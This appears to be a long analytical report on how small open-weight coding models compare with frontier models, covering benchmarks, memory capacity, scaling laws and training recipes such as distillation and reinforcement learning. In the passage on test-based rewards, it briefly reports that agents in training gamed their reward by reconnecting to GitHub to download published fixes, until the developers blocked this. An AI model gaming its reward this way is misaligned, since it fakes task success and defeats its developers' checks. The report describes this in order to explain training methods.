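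CAIS's scores for frontier models were closer to the developers' claims. On SWE-bench Pro, its scores for two Claude models and for three GPT-5.4 models in Codex were all within four points of the official ones. Qwen3.6-27B fell 8.6 points short on one benchmark and almost 20 on the other. If its successor's scores drop as much outside Qwen's own setup, the successor would no longer lead Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro.

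Another way to avoid contamination is to use new problems. SWE-rebench collects tasks from recent code changes each month, so models released earlier cannot have trained on them. AI-Radar, a news-summary site, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 51.7% of 48 such tasks in January 2026 and the open-weight MiniMax M2.5 solved 39.6%, a gap of 12.1 points. The two had scored 80.8% and 80.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a gap of 0.6 points, according to Aigazine. The gap was 10.7 points on the next month's 57 SWE-rebench tasks, according to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench*.

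By contrast, the gap between the open-weight Qwen3.5-397B and Opus 4.6 barely changed, from 4.6 points on SWE-bench Verified to 5.4 on the February tasks. There are so few February tasks that a twelve-point gap is only about six problems. These open-weight models all have more than 40 billion parameters. The nearest equivalent for small models is DeepSWE 1.1, where the best of them trail the frontier by 25 to 30 points, though many of the scores come from the models' developers.

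Better tests exist, but their makers have not yet run them on small models. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Lorenzo, Nicoletti and Pigott, 2026) uses 100 change requests that practising engineers wrote for 87 open-source projects, and keeps 76 of the requests private to limit contamination. The paper tests seven frontier models five times each. On 80 of the requests, no model earned full credit in all five runs.

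Evidence is also lacking on long tasks, where Zhou and colleagues saw the 30B version of GLM-4.7 fall furthest behind the large one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR concentrates on frontier models and does not appear to have published a time horizon for any recent model of 20 to 40 billion parameters. It found in an earlier evaluation that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable as frontier models of late 2024, but the DeepSeek models were far larger than 40 billion parameters.

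### Handing the coding to a small model

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Jain (2026) tested small models as assistants to a frontier model. Claude Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code, either wrote the code itself or had an open-weight model (the worker) write it and then inspected and applied the result. Jain scored the finished code with checks of its behaviour that were hidden from the models.

The first study ran five kinds of TypeScript task three times under each of three conditions. Opus 5.5 passed all 15 runs when it wrote the code itself. In the other two conditions, it delegated to Qwen3-Coder 30B-A3B, compressed to roughly 3 bits per weight. The delegated runs passed 12 out of 15 times under one set of instructions and 14 out of 15 under another, which let Opus 5.5 divide the work into packages. All 26 successful delegated runs kept Qwen's code.

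The sample is too small to show that delegation was worse, and the worker may not have caused all the failures. Opus 5.5 wrote a separate list of constraints for each job, but Jain's software did not forward it to the worker. The software also cut two prompts short, and both attempts failed.

The second study had stricter rules. With help from AI, Jain built 15 synthetic TypeScript repositories that called for bug fixes, new features, changes across several files, refactoring and test-driven repairs, and ran each one three times. The worker got one attempt, with a limit of two minutes and 4,096 output tokens. It had to return its code in a fixed JSON format and leave the parameter lists of existing exported functions unchanged. Opus 5.5 could still reject the code. The workers were Qwen3-Coder again and NVIDIA's Nemotron Cascade 2, both with about 30 billion total parameters and 3 billion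 active. Both ran as 4-bit copies on a laptop with 32 GB of memory.

| Outcome of 45 sessions | Opus 5.5 alone | Nemotron Cascade 2 as worker | Qwen3-Coder 30B-A3B as worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the hidden checks | 45 | 12 | 0 |
| Failed: changed a parameter list | – | 13 | 26 |
| Failed: invalid JSON | – | 4 | 13 |
| Failed: Opus 5.5 rejected the code | – | 8 | 5 |
| Failed: out of time, cancelled or not reviewed | – | 8 | 1 |

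Opus 5.5 rewrote the code in one of Nemotron's 12 passes. Contrary to the written plan, Jain also replaced 16 sessions that hit a subscription limit before they started. If those sessions count as failures, Opus 5.5 alone has 37 passes and Nemotron has 8.

Many of the parameter-list failures were trivial. Programmers often start an unused parameter's name with an underscore, and the workers sometimes removed the underscore once the code used that parameter. Jain's rule forbade this change, although it doesn't affect ordinary callers of the function. Jain later ran the hidden checks on the 36 pieces of code that had failed only for this reason, and 19 passed unchanged, 12 from Qwen3-Coder and 7 from Nemotron.

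Adding those to the original results would give Qwen3-Coder 12 out of 45 and Nemotron 19. These are the highest scores a looser naming rule could give, because Opus 5.5 might have rejected some of the code on inspection. The naming rule therefore explains Qwen3-Coder's score of zero but only part of the gap to Opus 5.5. The other 17 pieces of code failed for reasons unrelated to naming, such as wrong numbers, errors and missed edge cases.

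Delegation did not save money either. In the first study, each success cost about $0.14 in Opus 5.5 tokens when it worked alone and $0.20 or $0.21 when it delegated. In the second, each cost $0.15 alone and $1.31 with Nemotron. These figures include failed attempts but not the cost of running the worker. Opus 5.5 still had to describe each task, read the result and deal with failures, which probably used more tokens than it saved by not writing the code.

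This is weak evidence about the best small models of late 2026. Both workers are older than Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling 2 Mini. In the second study, a worker also had to write its code in one attempt from the files it was given, whereas a coding agent can run the tests, read the errors and try again. The tasks were synthetic and the data are private. Jain is developing self-hosted AI infrastructure that may have commercial uses, though that interest is more likely to lead someone to overstate small models' performance than to understate it.

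Jain's logs from ordinary work also show problems that benchmark scores don't measure. Of 2,816 timed exchanges with locally run and self-hosted models, 157 (about 6%) ended in an error such as an empty reply or a broken connection. Gemma 4 26B-A4B usually started replying within about three seconds when it could reuse stored data from earlier in the conversation. When it could not, and the prompt was over 30,000 tokens long, the median wait was 69 seconds. These are one person's records across several setups, so the figures may differ on other machines.

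### What programmers report

Programmers who have used these models disagree about them, and their accounts are personal impressions rather than measurements. Willison (2026) quotes a June comment by Georgi Gerganov, who created llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models locally. Gerganov had used Qwen3.6-27B almost daily for a month and a half, on a Mac or a machine with an RTX 5090 card, and called it "a very capable local model for coding tasks". He described the work as "small mundane tasks" for a software project, with "nothing really impressive". Gerganov is an expert with a stake in local models, and he runs the model in a stripped-down harness with a short custom prompt, so other users may find it harder to get the same results.

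Jain's experience with open-weight models of various sizes was more mixed. Some described a command instead of running it, and others changed function signatures that should have stayed the same. Jain adjusted prompts and expectations to suit each model.

Opinions on Qwen3.8-27B are just as divided. On Qwen's discussion page for the model, one user complains that the developers tuned it for benchmarks by making very long thinking the default. Another calls the first 12 hours with it "life changing" and doubts that tuning alone could produce such scores. A third says it beats Opus 4.6 only on Alibaba's own benchmarks. That is wrong because Scale AI made SWE-bench Pro, though Qwen ran the test.

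Users can reduce the model's long thinking, but Qwen warns that this may lead to more failures and retries, and so take longer overall. In the discussion thread *Qwen3.8 27B scores 52 on Artificial Analysis*, one user is amazed that a model of this quality runs comfortably on two RTX 3090 cards. Another worries that the model will fill its context quickly and lose track of earlier steps on long tasks.

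Some of this disagreement may be due to luck. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had coding agents improve the same machine-learning program hundreds of times, about half the time with GLM-5.3 and half with the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash. The larger model did better on average, but if a programmer had tried each model once, the smaller one would have done better 28% of the time.

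## What does a small parameter count limit?

Small models could trail on long repository tasks because of how developers train them, the hardware people run them on, or their size. The two main reasons to suspect size are that a model with fewer parameters can store less information and that extra training data lowers its prediction error only to a certain level. But some researchers argue that hard tasks mostly need reasoning, and that reasoning takes few parameters.

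### How much a model can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much knowledge models can store by using invented facts, so that they knew exactly how much there was to learn. They generated biographies of up to 20 million fictional people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, and trained language models on them from scratch. From how accurately a model recalled these details, they calculated the minimum number of bits needed for that accuracy, then divided by the number of parameters. After enough training, models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter.

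At that rate, 27 billion parameters can hold 54 billion bits, or 6.75 GB. Qwen's 2.4-trillion-parameter model could hold 600 GB, 89 times as much. Still, Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge.

Real models probably store less than 2 bits per parameter. To reach that capacity, each fact had to appear about 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter. When seven of every eight training tokens were junk, the capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20.

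Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, by a different method. They trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and measured memorisation as how many fewer bits it took to encode the strings with the model than without it. As they added more strings, this saving levelled off at the model's capacity, which was about 25 million bits for a model with 6.86 million parameters.

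Random strings test raw memory, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts that a model could recall. The raw figure also depends on the setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the random-data method to another family of small models and found only 0.78 bits per parameter. Based on the three figures, a 27B model could store between 2.6 and 12 GB. This is a long extrapolation from much smaller models, but if capacity grows in proportion to size, the ratio of 89 holds whichever figure is right.

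Factual recall in released models also rises with size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) tested 201 models on 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Among the 93 open-weight models used to fit the trend, accuracy rose about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. On that trend line, a 27B model answers about 47% of the questions correctly and a 2.4-trillion-parameter model about 78%. For mixture-of-experts models, the total parameter count predicted the score better than the active count did.

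Li also ran the calculation backwards to estimate the size of proprietary models. Claude Fable 5 comes out at about 3.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 11.2 trillion. These estimates are rough. Claude Opus 4.8 comes out at 236 billion, compared with 1.6 trillion for Opus 4.6, probably because Opus 4.8 declines to answer more often. But even the bottom of the range for Fable 5 is about 40 times the size of a 27B model.

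### Which coding tasks need stored knowledge

A coding agent can look up much of what it needs to know. It can open the file with the bug, search for every place that calls a function, read the source of an installed library and run the tests. A company's private code normally isn't in any public model's weights, so a frontier model has to read it too.

Stored knowledge matters more when the information a task needs is not on the machine. The task may involve a rare library whose documentation is online, while the agent has no internet access. Maintainers may follow conventions that nobody wrote down. Requirements can also go unstated, as in most of the real requests that Kim and colleagues collected, and the model then has to infer them from what it knows of similar programs. An agent also needs knowledge to decide what to look up. For example, it can look up how to release a database lock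 only once it suspects that a lock is causing the problem.

Li's results suggest that a model's recall of a fact depends more on how often that fact appears in text than on how famous its subject is. For well-known institutions and places, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47% of the time. A small model might similarly know a popular library well but misremember an option that changed between versions, though this is a guess because Li's questions were not about code.

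*The Cost of Compression* (2026) derives a limit which predicts that a model with fixed memory will recall each fact less accurately as it learns more independent facts. In code, a model with a faulty memory might call a function that does not exist. An agent usually discovers this error as soon as it runs the program. If the model misremembers a default setting, the error is harder to catch because the program may still run and pass its tests.

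### Why more training data is not enough

The second argument for size comes from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. They predict a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, use this form:

L = aN^(−α) + bD^(−β)

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and a, b, α and β are constants fitted to the data. The first term shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as the training data grows. With unlimited data, the second term disappears and the loss settles at aN^(−α), so a model of fixed size cannot get below that value by training on more of the same data.

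The table works through an example with invented numbers. Both exponents are 0.3, and each term starts at 0.20 for the small model.

| Training data | Loss of the small model | Loss of a model 89 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25 |
| 10 times as much | 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 |
| 100 times as much | 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 | 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 |
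| Unlimited | 0.20 | 0.05 |

With 100 times the data, the small model matches the large model's original performance. But the large model's developers can use the extra data too, which puts their model ahead again.

Xiao and colleagues convert loss to a coding score with an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends. On an easy benchmark, two models with clearly different losses can therefore get almost the same score, which may help explain why small models tie with large ones on simple exercises and fall behind on long tasks. The loss floor also depends on the model's design and the quality of its training data, so a 27B model built in 2026 can have a lower floor than one built in 2023.

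### The cognitive core

The main reply to both arguments is the "cognitive core", an idea associated with Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI and Tesla researcher. A cognitive core would be a model of perhaps a few billion parameters that can reason but lacks encyclopaedic knowledge, so it looks up facts when it needs them. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy guessed that about a billion parameters could be enough, and he expected a very productive conversation with such a model "in 20 years".

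Karpathy argues that much of the internet text models are trained to predict is garbage, and that only a very large model can compress it all. "Most of that compression is memory work instead of cognitive work," he told Patel. He thinks a much smaller model could learn to think from a cleaner dataset that held mostly examples of thinking. According to The Decoder's *AI models might need to scale down to scale up again*, he believes that even a model the size of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, could count as "smart" if it had a perfect training set.

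Nobody has such a dataset. In a post that Willison quotes, Karpathy explains that demonstrations of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the text people have written. Developers therefore need larger models to rewrite the data into a better form before they can make models smaller. A small model would then learn from the rewritten data or from the large model's outputs.

In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, mixing junk text into the training data cut a model's capacity to store useful knowledge by a factor of 20. Putting a marker in front of the useful text, much as a web address identifies a page from Wikipedia, reduced the loss to a factor of 2. Cleaner data can therefore let the same number of parameters store far more useful information, at least for facts.

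Even if Karpathy is right, small models will lag behind the frontier if labs need a strong large model to make a good small one. He also accepts that a core would need some basic knowledge, because a model that looks everything up cannot "think in your head".

Goedecke's doubts about separating reasoning from knowledge start from how people learn. People learn a technique from particular examples and can apply it more widely only after using it many times. If models learn similarly, removing the examples could remove the technique. A programmer who has fixed many bugs caused by two processes writing to the same file will quickly suspect the same cause next time, and it is hard to say how much of that skill is general reasoning and how much is memory.

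Goedecke also objects that broad abstractions may take many parameters, drawing on Anthropic's research into what happens inside models. When a small model gets a question about dogs, only a "dog" pattern becomes active, while a large model also has patterns for broader ideas such as "animal" or "pet". A programming equivalent would be recognizing that charging a customer twice and sending an email twice are both cases of repeating an operation that should run only once.

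### A 3B model with frontier scores on puzzles

The best evidence for the cognitive core comes from *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese social media company Sina Weibo. The researchers further trained a 3B coding model on worked solutions from stronger models and on problems whose answers a computer can check. The resulting model matches much larger models on some tests but not on others. The scores for the larger models come from their developers' reports and from public leaderboards.

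| Test | What it measures | VibeThinker-3B | GLM-5 (744B) | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME26 | Competition mathematics | 94.3 | 95.8 | 91.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Programming puzzles | 80.2 | 85.5 | 87.4 |
| OJBench | Programming puzzles, with lower scores for every model | 38.6 | 55.0 | 58.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 70.2 | 86.0 | 91.9 |

Xu and colleagues also tested the model on LeetCode programming contests from April and May 2026, to reduce the chance that it had already seen the problems. Its solutions passed in 123 of 128 submissions, compared with 111 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 128 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The submissions cover only 32 problems, with four attempts at each.

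The Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis, proposed to explain the pattern, divides abilities into two kinds by how they use parameters. Reasoning that a computer can check, as in mathematics and programming puzzles, consists of searching, testing conditions and correcting errors, and according to the hypothesis it can fit into a small, reusable core. Broad knowledge needs many parameters because it covers so many separate facts and unusual cases.

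The low score on science questions fits this hypothesis, but the OJBench result fits less well. OJBench problems are also self-contained and easy to check, yet the 3B model trails by 16 to 20 points there, compared with 5 to 7 on LiveCodeBench. Harder puzzles may need something that this model's parameters don't contain. The hypothesis was also proposed after the results it explains. A proper test would be to train models of several sizes in the same way and see which scores rise with size.

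We can infer little about repository work from these results, because Xu and colleagues report no repository benchmark. The training they describe covers mathematics, code, science, chat and instruction following, but not tool use. A coding agent has to work out which of thousands of files matter and what the person requesting the change wants. Under the hypothesis, much of this counts as "unusual cases".

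*Co-LMLM* (2026) trains models from the start to copy facts from an external database instead of memorising them in their weights. These models predicted text better than ordinary models and were more precise about facts, while their general language understanding stayed about the same. This shows that facts can be moved out of the weights without harming other abilities. But the cognitive core argument also requires a small model to reason better when it has less to memorise.

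*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) hides the names of people, places and other entities in all the training text, so the model has little chance to learn facts about them. Its experiments train on at most 10 billion tokens and test factual reading, so they don't show whether a model without stored facts could program well. The stage of training at which a model learns to look things up may also matter. *Search From the Start* (2026) finds that models that learned to search the web during initial training kept an advantage over models that learned only afterwards.

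### Capability per parameter

Small models have improved quickly without growing. Xiao and colleagues measure this with capability density, which is a model's effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is their estimate of how many parameters a reference model would need to get the same benchmark score. A 3B model that performs like a 6B reference model has a density of 2.

Across 29 open-weight models, the highest density on record, meaning capability per parameter, doubled about every 3.3 months, a trend called the densing law. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released in February 2024, did about as well as Mistral-7B, released four months earlier, with roughly a third of the parameters. According to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, a later version of the analysis, with 51 models released up to April 2025, puts the doubling time at 3.5 months.

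If that rate continued, a 27B model would need about 6.5 doublings, or 23 months, to match a 2.4-trillion-parameter model with today's best density. But small models have caught up with frontier models on some public coding benchmarks in six months to a year. This may be because the frontier models had a lower density than the best small ones, because developers tuned the small models to the benchmarks, or because coding ability has improved faster than the abilities the law is based on.

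The method has weaknesses. Two of its five benchmarks test coding, but both use short, self-contained functions. The reference models trained to fit the scaling formula had at most 828 million parameters, so larger effective sizes are extrapolations. The S-shaped curve flattens near the top of a benchmark, so a small rise in score there becomes a very large rise in effective size. A model that had seen some of the test answers would look much denser than it is.

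Even if the law is exactly right, it doesn't imply that small models will catch up with large ones. The team assumes that models of different sizes have the same density if developers build them with the same methods and train them fully. When density doubles, the effective sizes of a 27B model and a 2.4-trillion-parameter model both double if both use the new methods, so the larger model's effective size is still 89 times the smaller one's.

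Li tested whether the densing law also holds for stored facts. If it did, accuracy on the factual questions should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month among models of the same size. Across 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, it rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Scores on GPQA Diamond, which depends more on reasoning, rose by about 2 points a month at a fixed size. These results are better evidence that the law does not extend to obscure facts than that it is false, as Li claims, because Li accepts that reasoning ability per parameter has been rising.

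Repository coding has also improved a great deal at a fixed size. Qwen3.8-27B scores much higher than Qwen3.6-27B on DeepSWE 1.1, so the earlier model was far from the limit of its size. If Li is right, the newer model can't store many more facts, so most of the gain must have come from better use of the same number of parameters. But size still made a large difference between the two versions of GLM-4.7 that Zhou and colleagues compared, most of all on the longest tasks.

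## How much coding ability can better training add at the same size?

Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, scores higher on coding than Qwen3.6-27B, released that April, although the two models are the same size. Qwen's card for the newer model and *Qwen3.6 27B GGUF*, a copy of the older model's card, describe the same design. Both models have 64 layers, represent each token with 5,120 numbers between layers, and use the same two kinds of attention layer (the parts of a model that draw on earlier tokens) in the same order. The score on DeepSWE 1.1 rose from 13.3 to 42.2, or from about 15 to about 48 of its 113 tasks, and the score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 53.5 to 61.7.

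Both models are dense and share one attention design, so neither mixture of experts nor multi-head latent attention can explain the rise. Qwen also reports the same harness and context length for both on DeepSWE 1.1, so the most likely cause is training. Among the text benchmarks on Qwen's model card, scores rose most on DeepSWE 1.1 and QwenSWEBench, which both test agents on software tasks. The score on GPQA Diamond, which tests science questions, rose only from 87.8 to 89.2. Extra training aimed at agent work would produce this pattern. The score on one visual reasoning test rose even more, from 28.9 to 65.7, so the new training probably covered more than agent work.

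Qwen has not disclosed the training data or computing power behind either model, so the comparison cannot show whether the gain came from better methods or from more data and computing power. It also cannot show which stage of training produced the gain. The newer model thinks at its highest effort setting by default, and if it writes more per task than the older one did, some of the improvement comes from extra computation at run time.

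In April, Alibaba Cloud reported a SWE-bench Pro score of 53.5 for Qwen3.6-27B, using an in-house harness and a 200,000-token context window. In August, Qwen published the same score but gave the conditions as Claude Code and a 256,000-token window. The match may be a coincidence, but if Qwen reused the April score, the change of harness could account for part of the 8.2-point rise.

### How developers train a coding agent

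Qwen mentions reinforcement learning "scaled across million-agent environments" in its code repository, and its *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes an earlier version of such training in detail. The model in that report has 80 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, so it is too large to count as a small model, but developers of small models follow much the same steps.

The first step is to build a large supply of tasks whose solutions a computer can check. One source is pull requests, which are code changes that programmers propose to a project. Qwen split each one into the code before the fix, the fix and the tests. An agent built a container, which is an isolated environment with everything the software needs to run, and a script to distinguish the faulty code from the repaired code. This produced 807,693 tasks from 52,960 repositories. The other source is working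 code to which a model or a simple rule adds bugs. Qwen kept a bug only if it made existing tests fail and undoing it made them pass again. This produced another 851,898 tasks from 5,019 repositories.

In the second step, a stronger model called the teacher works on such tasks while software records its sessions, including every command, edit and result. Qwen's teacher was Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B, running in six harnesses. Qwen discarded sessions in which the teacher failed the task or issued malformed commands.

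A smaller model, the student, then learns from the recorded sessions, a process called distillation. At each point in a session, the student predicts the teacher's next tokens, and training adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's choices more likely. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) leaves command output out of the training signal, so the student learns to choose actions instead of predicting what the computer will print.

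The last step is reinforcement learning, with test results as the reward. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, use a method that samples several attempts at each task and scores each attempt against the group:

A = (R − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here R is the attempt's reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes the choices in attempts with a positive A more likely and those in attempts with a negative A less likely. If two of eight attempts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so A is about +1.7 for each pass and −0.6 for each failure. If all eight fail, A is zero for every attempt and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore usually fine-tune a weak model on a teacher's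 sessions first, so that it solves some tasks before reinforcement learning begins.

Rewards based on tests can also teach a model to cheat. Qwen had removed the links from its training repositories to GitHub, where the fixes are published. As training went on, agents learned to reconnect the repositories or download the fixes with other commands. Qwen then blocked any command that combined a repository's address with a network tool, and found no more of this cheating when it inspected sessions by hand. With the block in place, the average session grew from 50 turns to 130 during training. Part of the model's gain was the ability to work for longer, which takes users more time and tokens.

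### What the open studies found

Several groups have published their methods and scores in enough detail to show what training does at a fixed size. Besides Ludwig's and Han's, two projects started from Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from 2025: Shen, Tormoen and colleagues' *SERA* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, and Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* (2026). The table also includes DeepSWE-Preview, a 32B model trained with reinforcement learning and no teacher. It is unrelated to the DeepSWE benchmark.

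| Model | Starting model | Teacher | Training | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-TRACE-30B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Claude and MiniMax 2.5 | Sessions on 60,000 planted bugs, then reinforcement learning | 63.5 |
| SWE-HERO-32B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 300,000 sessions without running code, then 13,000 with | 62.2 |
| CoderForge-Preview-32B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 155,000 successful sessions | 59.4 |
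| SERA-32B | Qwen3-32B | GLM-4.6 | Sessions that no tests had checked | 54.2 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | Qwen3-32B | None | Reinforcement learning | 42.2 |

These scores are evidence about training methods, but weak evidence of what a small model can do now, since Alibaba Cloud advertised 77.2 for Qwen3.6-27B. They are also a poor guide to which method is best, because the groups used different harnesses and context windows. For example, Shen and colleagues measured Devstral-Small-2, a 24B model, at 50.0 with a 32,000-token window and list it at 68.0 with 256,000.

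CoderForge added between 23 and 36 points to Qwen3-32B's score, depending on which measurement of the starting model is right. Together AI reports a gain of 23 points, which implies a starting score of 36.4. Shen and colleagues list the model at 24.4 before this training, and Han and colleagues list it at 23.2 in another harness. DeepSWE-Preview reached 42.2 with reinforcement learning alone, a gain of nearly 20 points over the lower starting scores.

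Han and colleagues' 30B model scored 56.4 after fine-tuning on ordinary successful sessions. They then had the teacher model propose several actions at every step of a session, and a checker with access to the hidden tests and the correct fix picked the best one. Fine-tuning on the resulting shorter sessions gave 59.2, and reinforcement learning with test results as the reward raised that to 61.1.

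Their last change was to the reward. One model writes a checklist for each task, covering points such as which files should change and how many steps are reasonable, and a second model uses it to give each attempt a score s between 0 and 1. The reward becomes R = γp + (1 − γ)s, where p is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. The weight γ is more than one half, so any passing attempt gets a higher reward than any failing one. When every attempt at a task fails, their checklist scores still differ, so the model being trained can learn from the better failures. With this reward, it scored 63.5 and used about 10% fewer tokens per task than with the simpler reward.

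Each of these steps added only two or three points, or 10 to 14 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Repeated runs of the same agent can differ by that much, so the order of the steps is less certain than the total gain of 7.1 points.

Ludwig and colleagues tested how much a model can learn from sessions in which nobody runs the code. Building a working container for every project is slow, and many older projects cannot be built at all. In the first stage, the teacher worked on 150,000 real pull requests by only reading and editing files. The second stage used 13,000 sessions with working containers. The model scored 57.5 with the first stage alone, 55.7 with the second alone, and 62.2 with both. On a version of the benchmark that covers other programming languages, the first stage raised the score from 30.8 to 44.1, although all the training tasks were in Python.

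More data of the same kind brought steadily smaller gains. Raising the number of pull requests from 4,000 to 150,000 lifted a 14B student's score from 42.1 to 49.1. Each doubling added about 1.3 points on average, and the early doublings added the most.

Shen and colleagues dropped tests from data collection. They gave a teacher a randomly chosen function in working code and told it that there was a bug nearby. Since no bug had been planted, the teacher usually improved something else, such as a missing check or untidy code. It then described its change as if for a pull request, and in a second session tried to reproduce the change from the description alone. The researchers compared the two sets of edits line by line, but students trained on sessions with matching edits did no better than those trained on sessions with mismatched edits. Shen and colleagues suggest that a failed session still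 teaches useful skills, such as finding the relevant code and turning a request into an edit.

This made the training cheap. Shen and colleagues spent about $2,000 to beat earlier fully open models, and they estimate that reinforcement learning would cost 26 times as much to reach the same score. Together AI spent $130,000 on the teacher's tokens alone. Reinforcement learning still needs reliable tests because its reward depends on them.

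Size still mattered when the training was the same:

| Recipe | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoderForge | 4B: 43.0 | – | 32B: 59.4 |
| SWE-TRACE | 4B: 38.9 | – | 30B: 63.5 |
| SWE-HERO | 7B: 52.7 | 14B: 60.8 | 32B: 62.2 |

Better training can outweigh a fourfold difference in size, as SWE-HERO's 7B model scores ten points above the 32B DeepSWE-Preview. But size still matters with all of these recipes. SWE-HERO's 14B and 32B models may have scored close together because both were approaching the level of their teacher, which scored 69.6.

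### Does a student stay behind its teacher?

If small models improve mainly by copying larger ones, they can never be the first to reach a new level of performance. Shen and colleagues write that a student model's performance is "largely bounded by the teacher's capability", and Ludwig and colleagues list the teacher as a limit of their method. Most students in these studies did score below their teachers. SWE-HERO-32B scored about seven points below its teacher, and CoderForge's 32B model scored about ten points below the same teacher.

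Shen and colleagues' comparison of two teachers is more direct evidence of a ceiling. Students of GLM-4.5-Air did as well as students of the stronger GLM-4.6 when trained on modest amounts of data, but with more data they stopped improving while the GLM-4.6 students continued to improve.

The delay this causes depends on who owns the teacher. Copying is quick. Shen and colleagues' $2,000 recipe took 40 days of work for a single graphics card, or little more than a day on the 32 cards they started with. Getting access to a good teacher takes longer. Companies with the strongest models often hide their models' full reasoning, which Shen and colleagues consider essential for good training data. Outside developers therefore often train on the output of open-weight teachers that already trail the frontier, so their students trail it too.

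A company that trains its own large model can begin distilling it before release. Qwen published its 2.4-trillion-parameter model on 12 August 2026 and its 27B model two days later. Qwen has not disclosed whether it distilled the small model from the large one. If it did, distillation caused almost no delay between the two releases. The small model still scored lower on every coding benchmark listed on both model cards.

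Students sometimes match their larger teachers. Shen and colleagues trained separate 32B students on 8,000 sessions each from a single project, at a cost of about $1,300, and compared them with their 110B teacher, GLM-4.5-Air. On benchmark tasks from Django, a web framework, the student solved 52.2% and the teacher 51.2%. On Sympy, a mathematics library, the student solved 51.1% and the teacher 48.9%. On Sphinx, a documentation tool, the student did worse, solving 37.1% against the teacher's 43.5%. The student's leads on Django and Sympy amount to about two tasks each, which is within the variation between runs.

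Shen and colleagues attribute the result to the student having details of the project in its weights, while the teacher has to read them from the context window. Dettmers (2026), a co-author of the study, argues that such training will help companies with their private code, which the teacher has never seen. The experiment used only well-known public projects, which the teacher had probably seen in training, so it may understate the benefit for private code. Dettmers also concedes that a 32B model "will not give you frontier performance right now".

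Qwen3-Coder-Next is a clearer case of a student outperforming its teacher. It has a sixth of the total parameters of its teacher, Qwen3-Coder-480B, which wrote many of its training sessions. Ludwig and colleagues list scores for both models in the same harness. On SWE-bench Verified, the student scored 71.3 and the teacher 69.6. On the version with other programming languages, the student scored 64.3 and the teacher 54.7. In Qwen's own tests, the student also led by 14 points on LiveCodeBench and by 6 on a code-editing benchmark, but trailed slightly on full-stack development and database queries.

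Three things probably helped it to get ahead:

- **A newer starting point.** Qwen3-Next, the general model that Qwen built on, already beat the teacher on LiveCodeBench, by 51.8 to 44.9, before any of the new coding training.
- **Rewards from tests.** In reinforcement learning a model can find solutions that the teacher never showed it.
- **Teachers of its own size.** Qwen trained four copies of the model as specialists, for example in web development and in repository work, and then distilled them into one model. Distillation does not always need a larger teacher.

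Training a student only on the teacher's successful sessions can also give it better examples than the teacher would produce in one attempt. Together AI's teacher solved 57.5% of one set of tasks on the first try and 73.9% within eight tries. CoderForge's student still finished below its teacher.

A model that surpasses its teacher can still be well behind the frontier. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 79.0 on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 71.3 for Qwen3-Coder-Next in the same harness, and Qwen acknowledges that a gap remains on complex, large-scale software tasks.

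Small models also depend on larger ones to prepare their training data, as Karpathy has argued. Qwen had its 480B model rewrite web pages into clean text before the smaller model trained on them. This raised the smaller model's score on one test of short programs from 54.4 to 63.1 and on another from 36.0 to 48.4.

### Large models gain from the same training

Better training closes the gap only if it helps small models more than large ones. Qwen's flagship improved over roughly the same months as its 27B model, as Qwen's figures for Qwen3.7-Max and its successor Qwen3.8-Max show:

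| Benchmark | 27B model, Qwen3.6 to Qwen3.8 | Flagship, Qwen3.7-Max to Qwen3.8-Max | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 13.3 → 42.2 | 21.6 → 56.6 | 8.3 | 14.4 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 53.5 → 61.7 | 60.6 → 67.7 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
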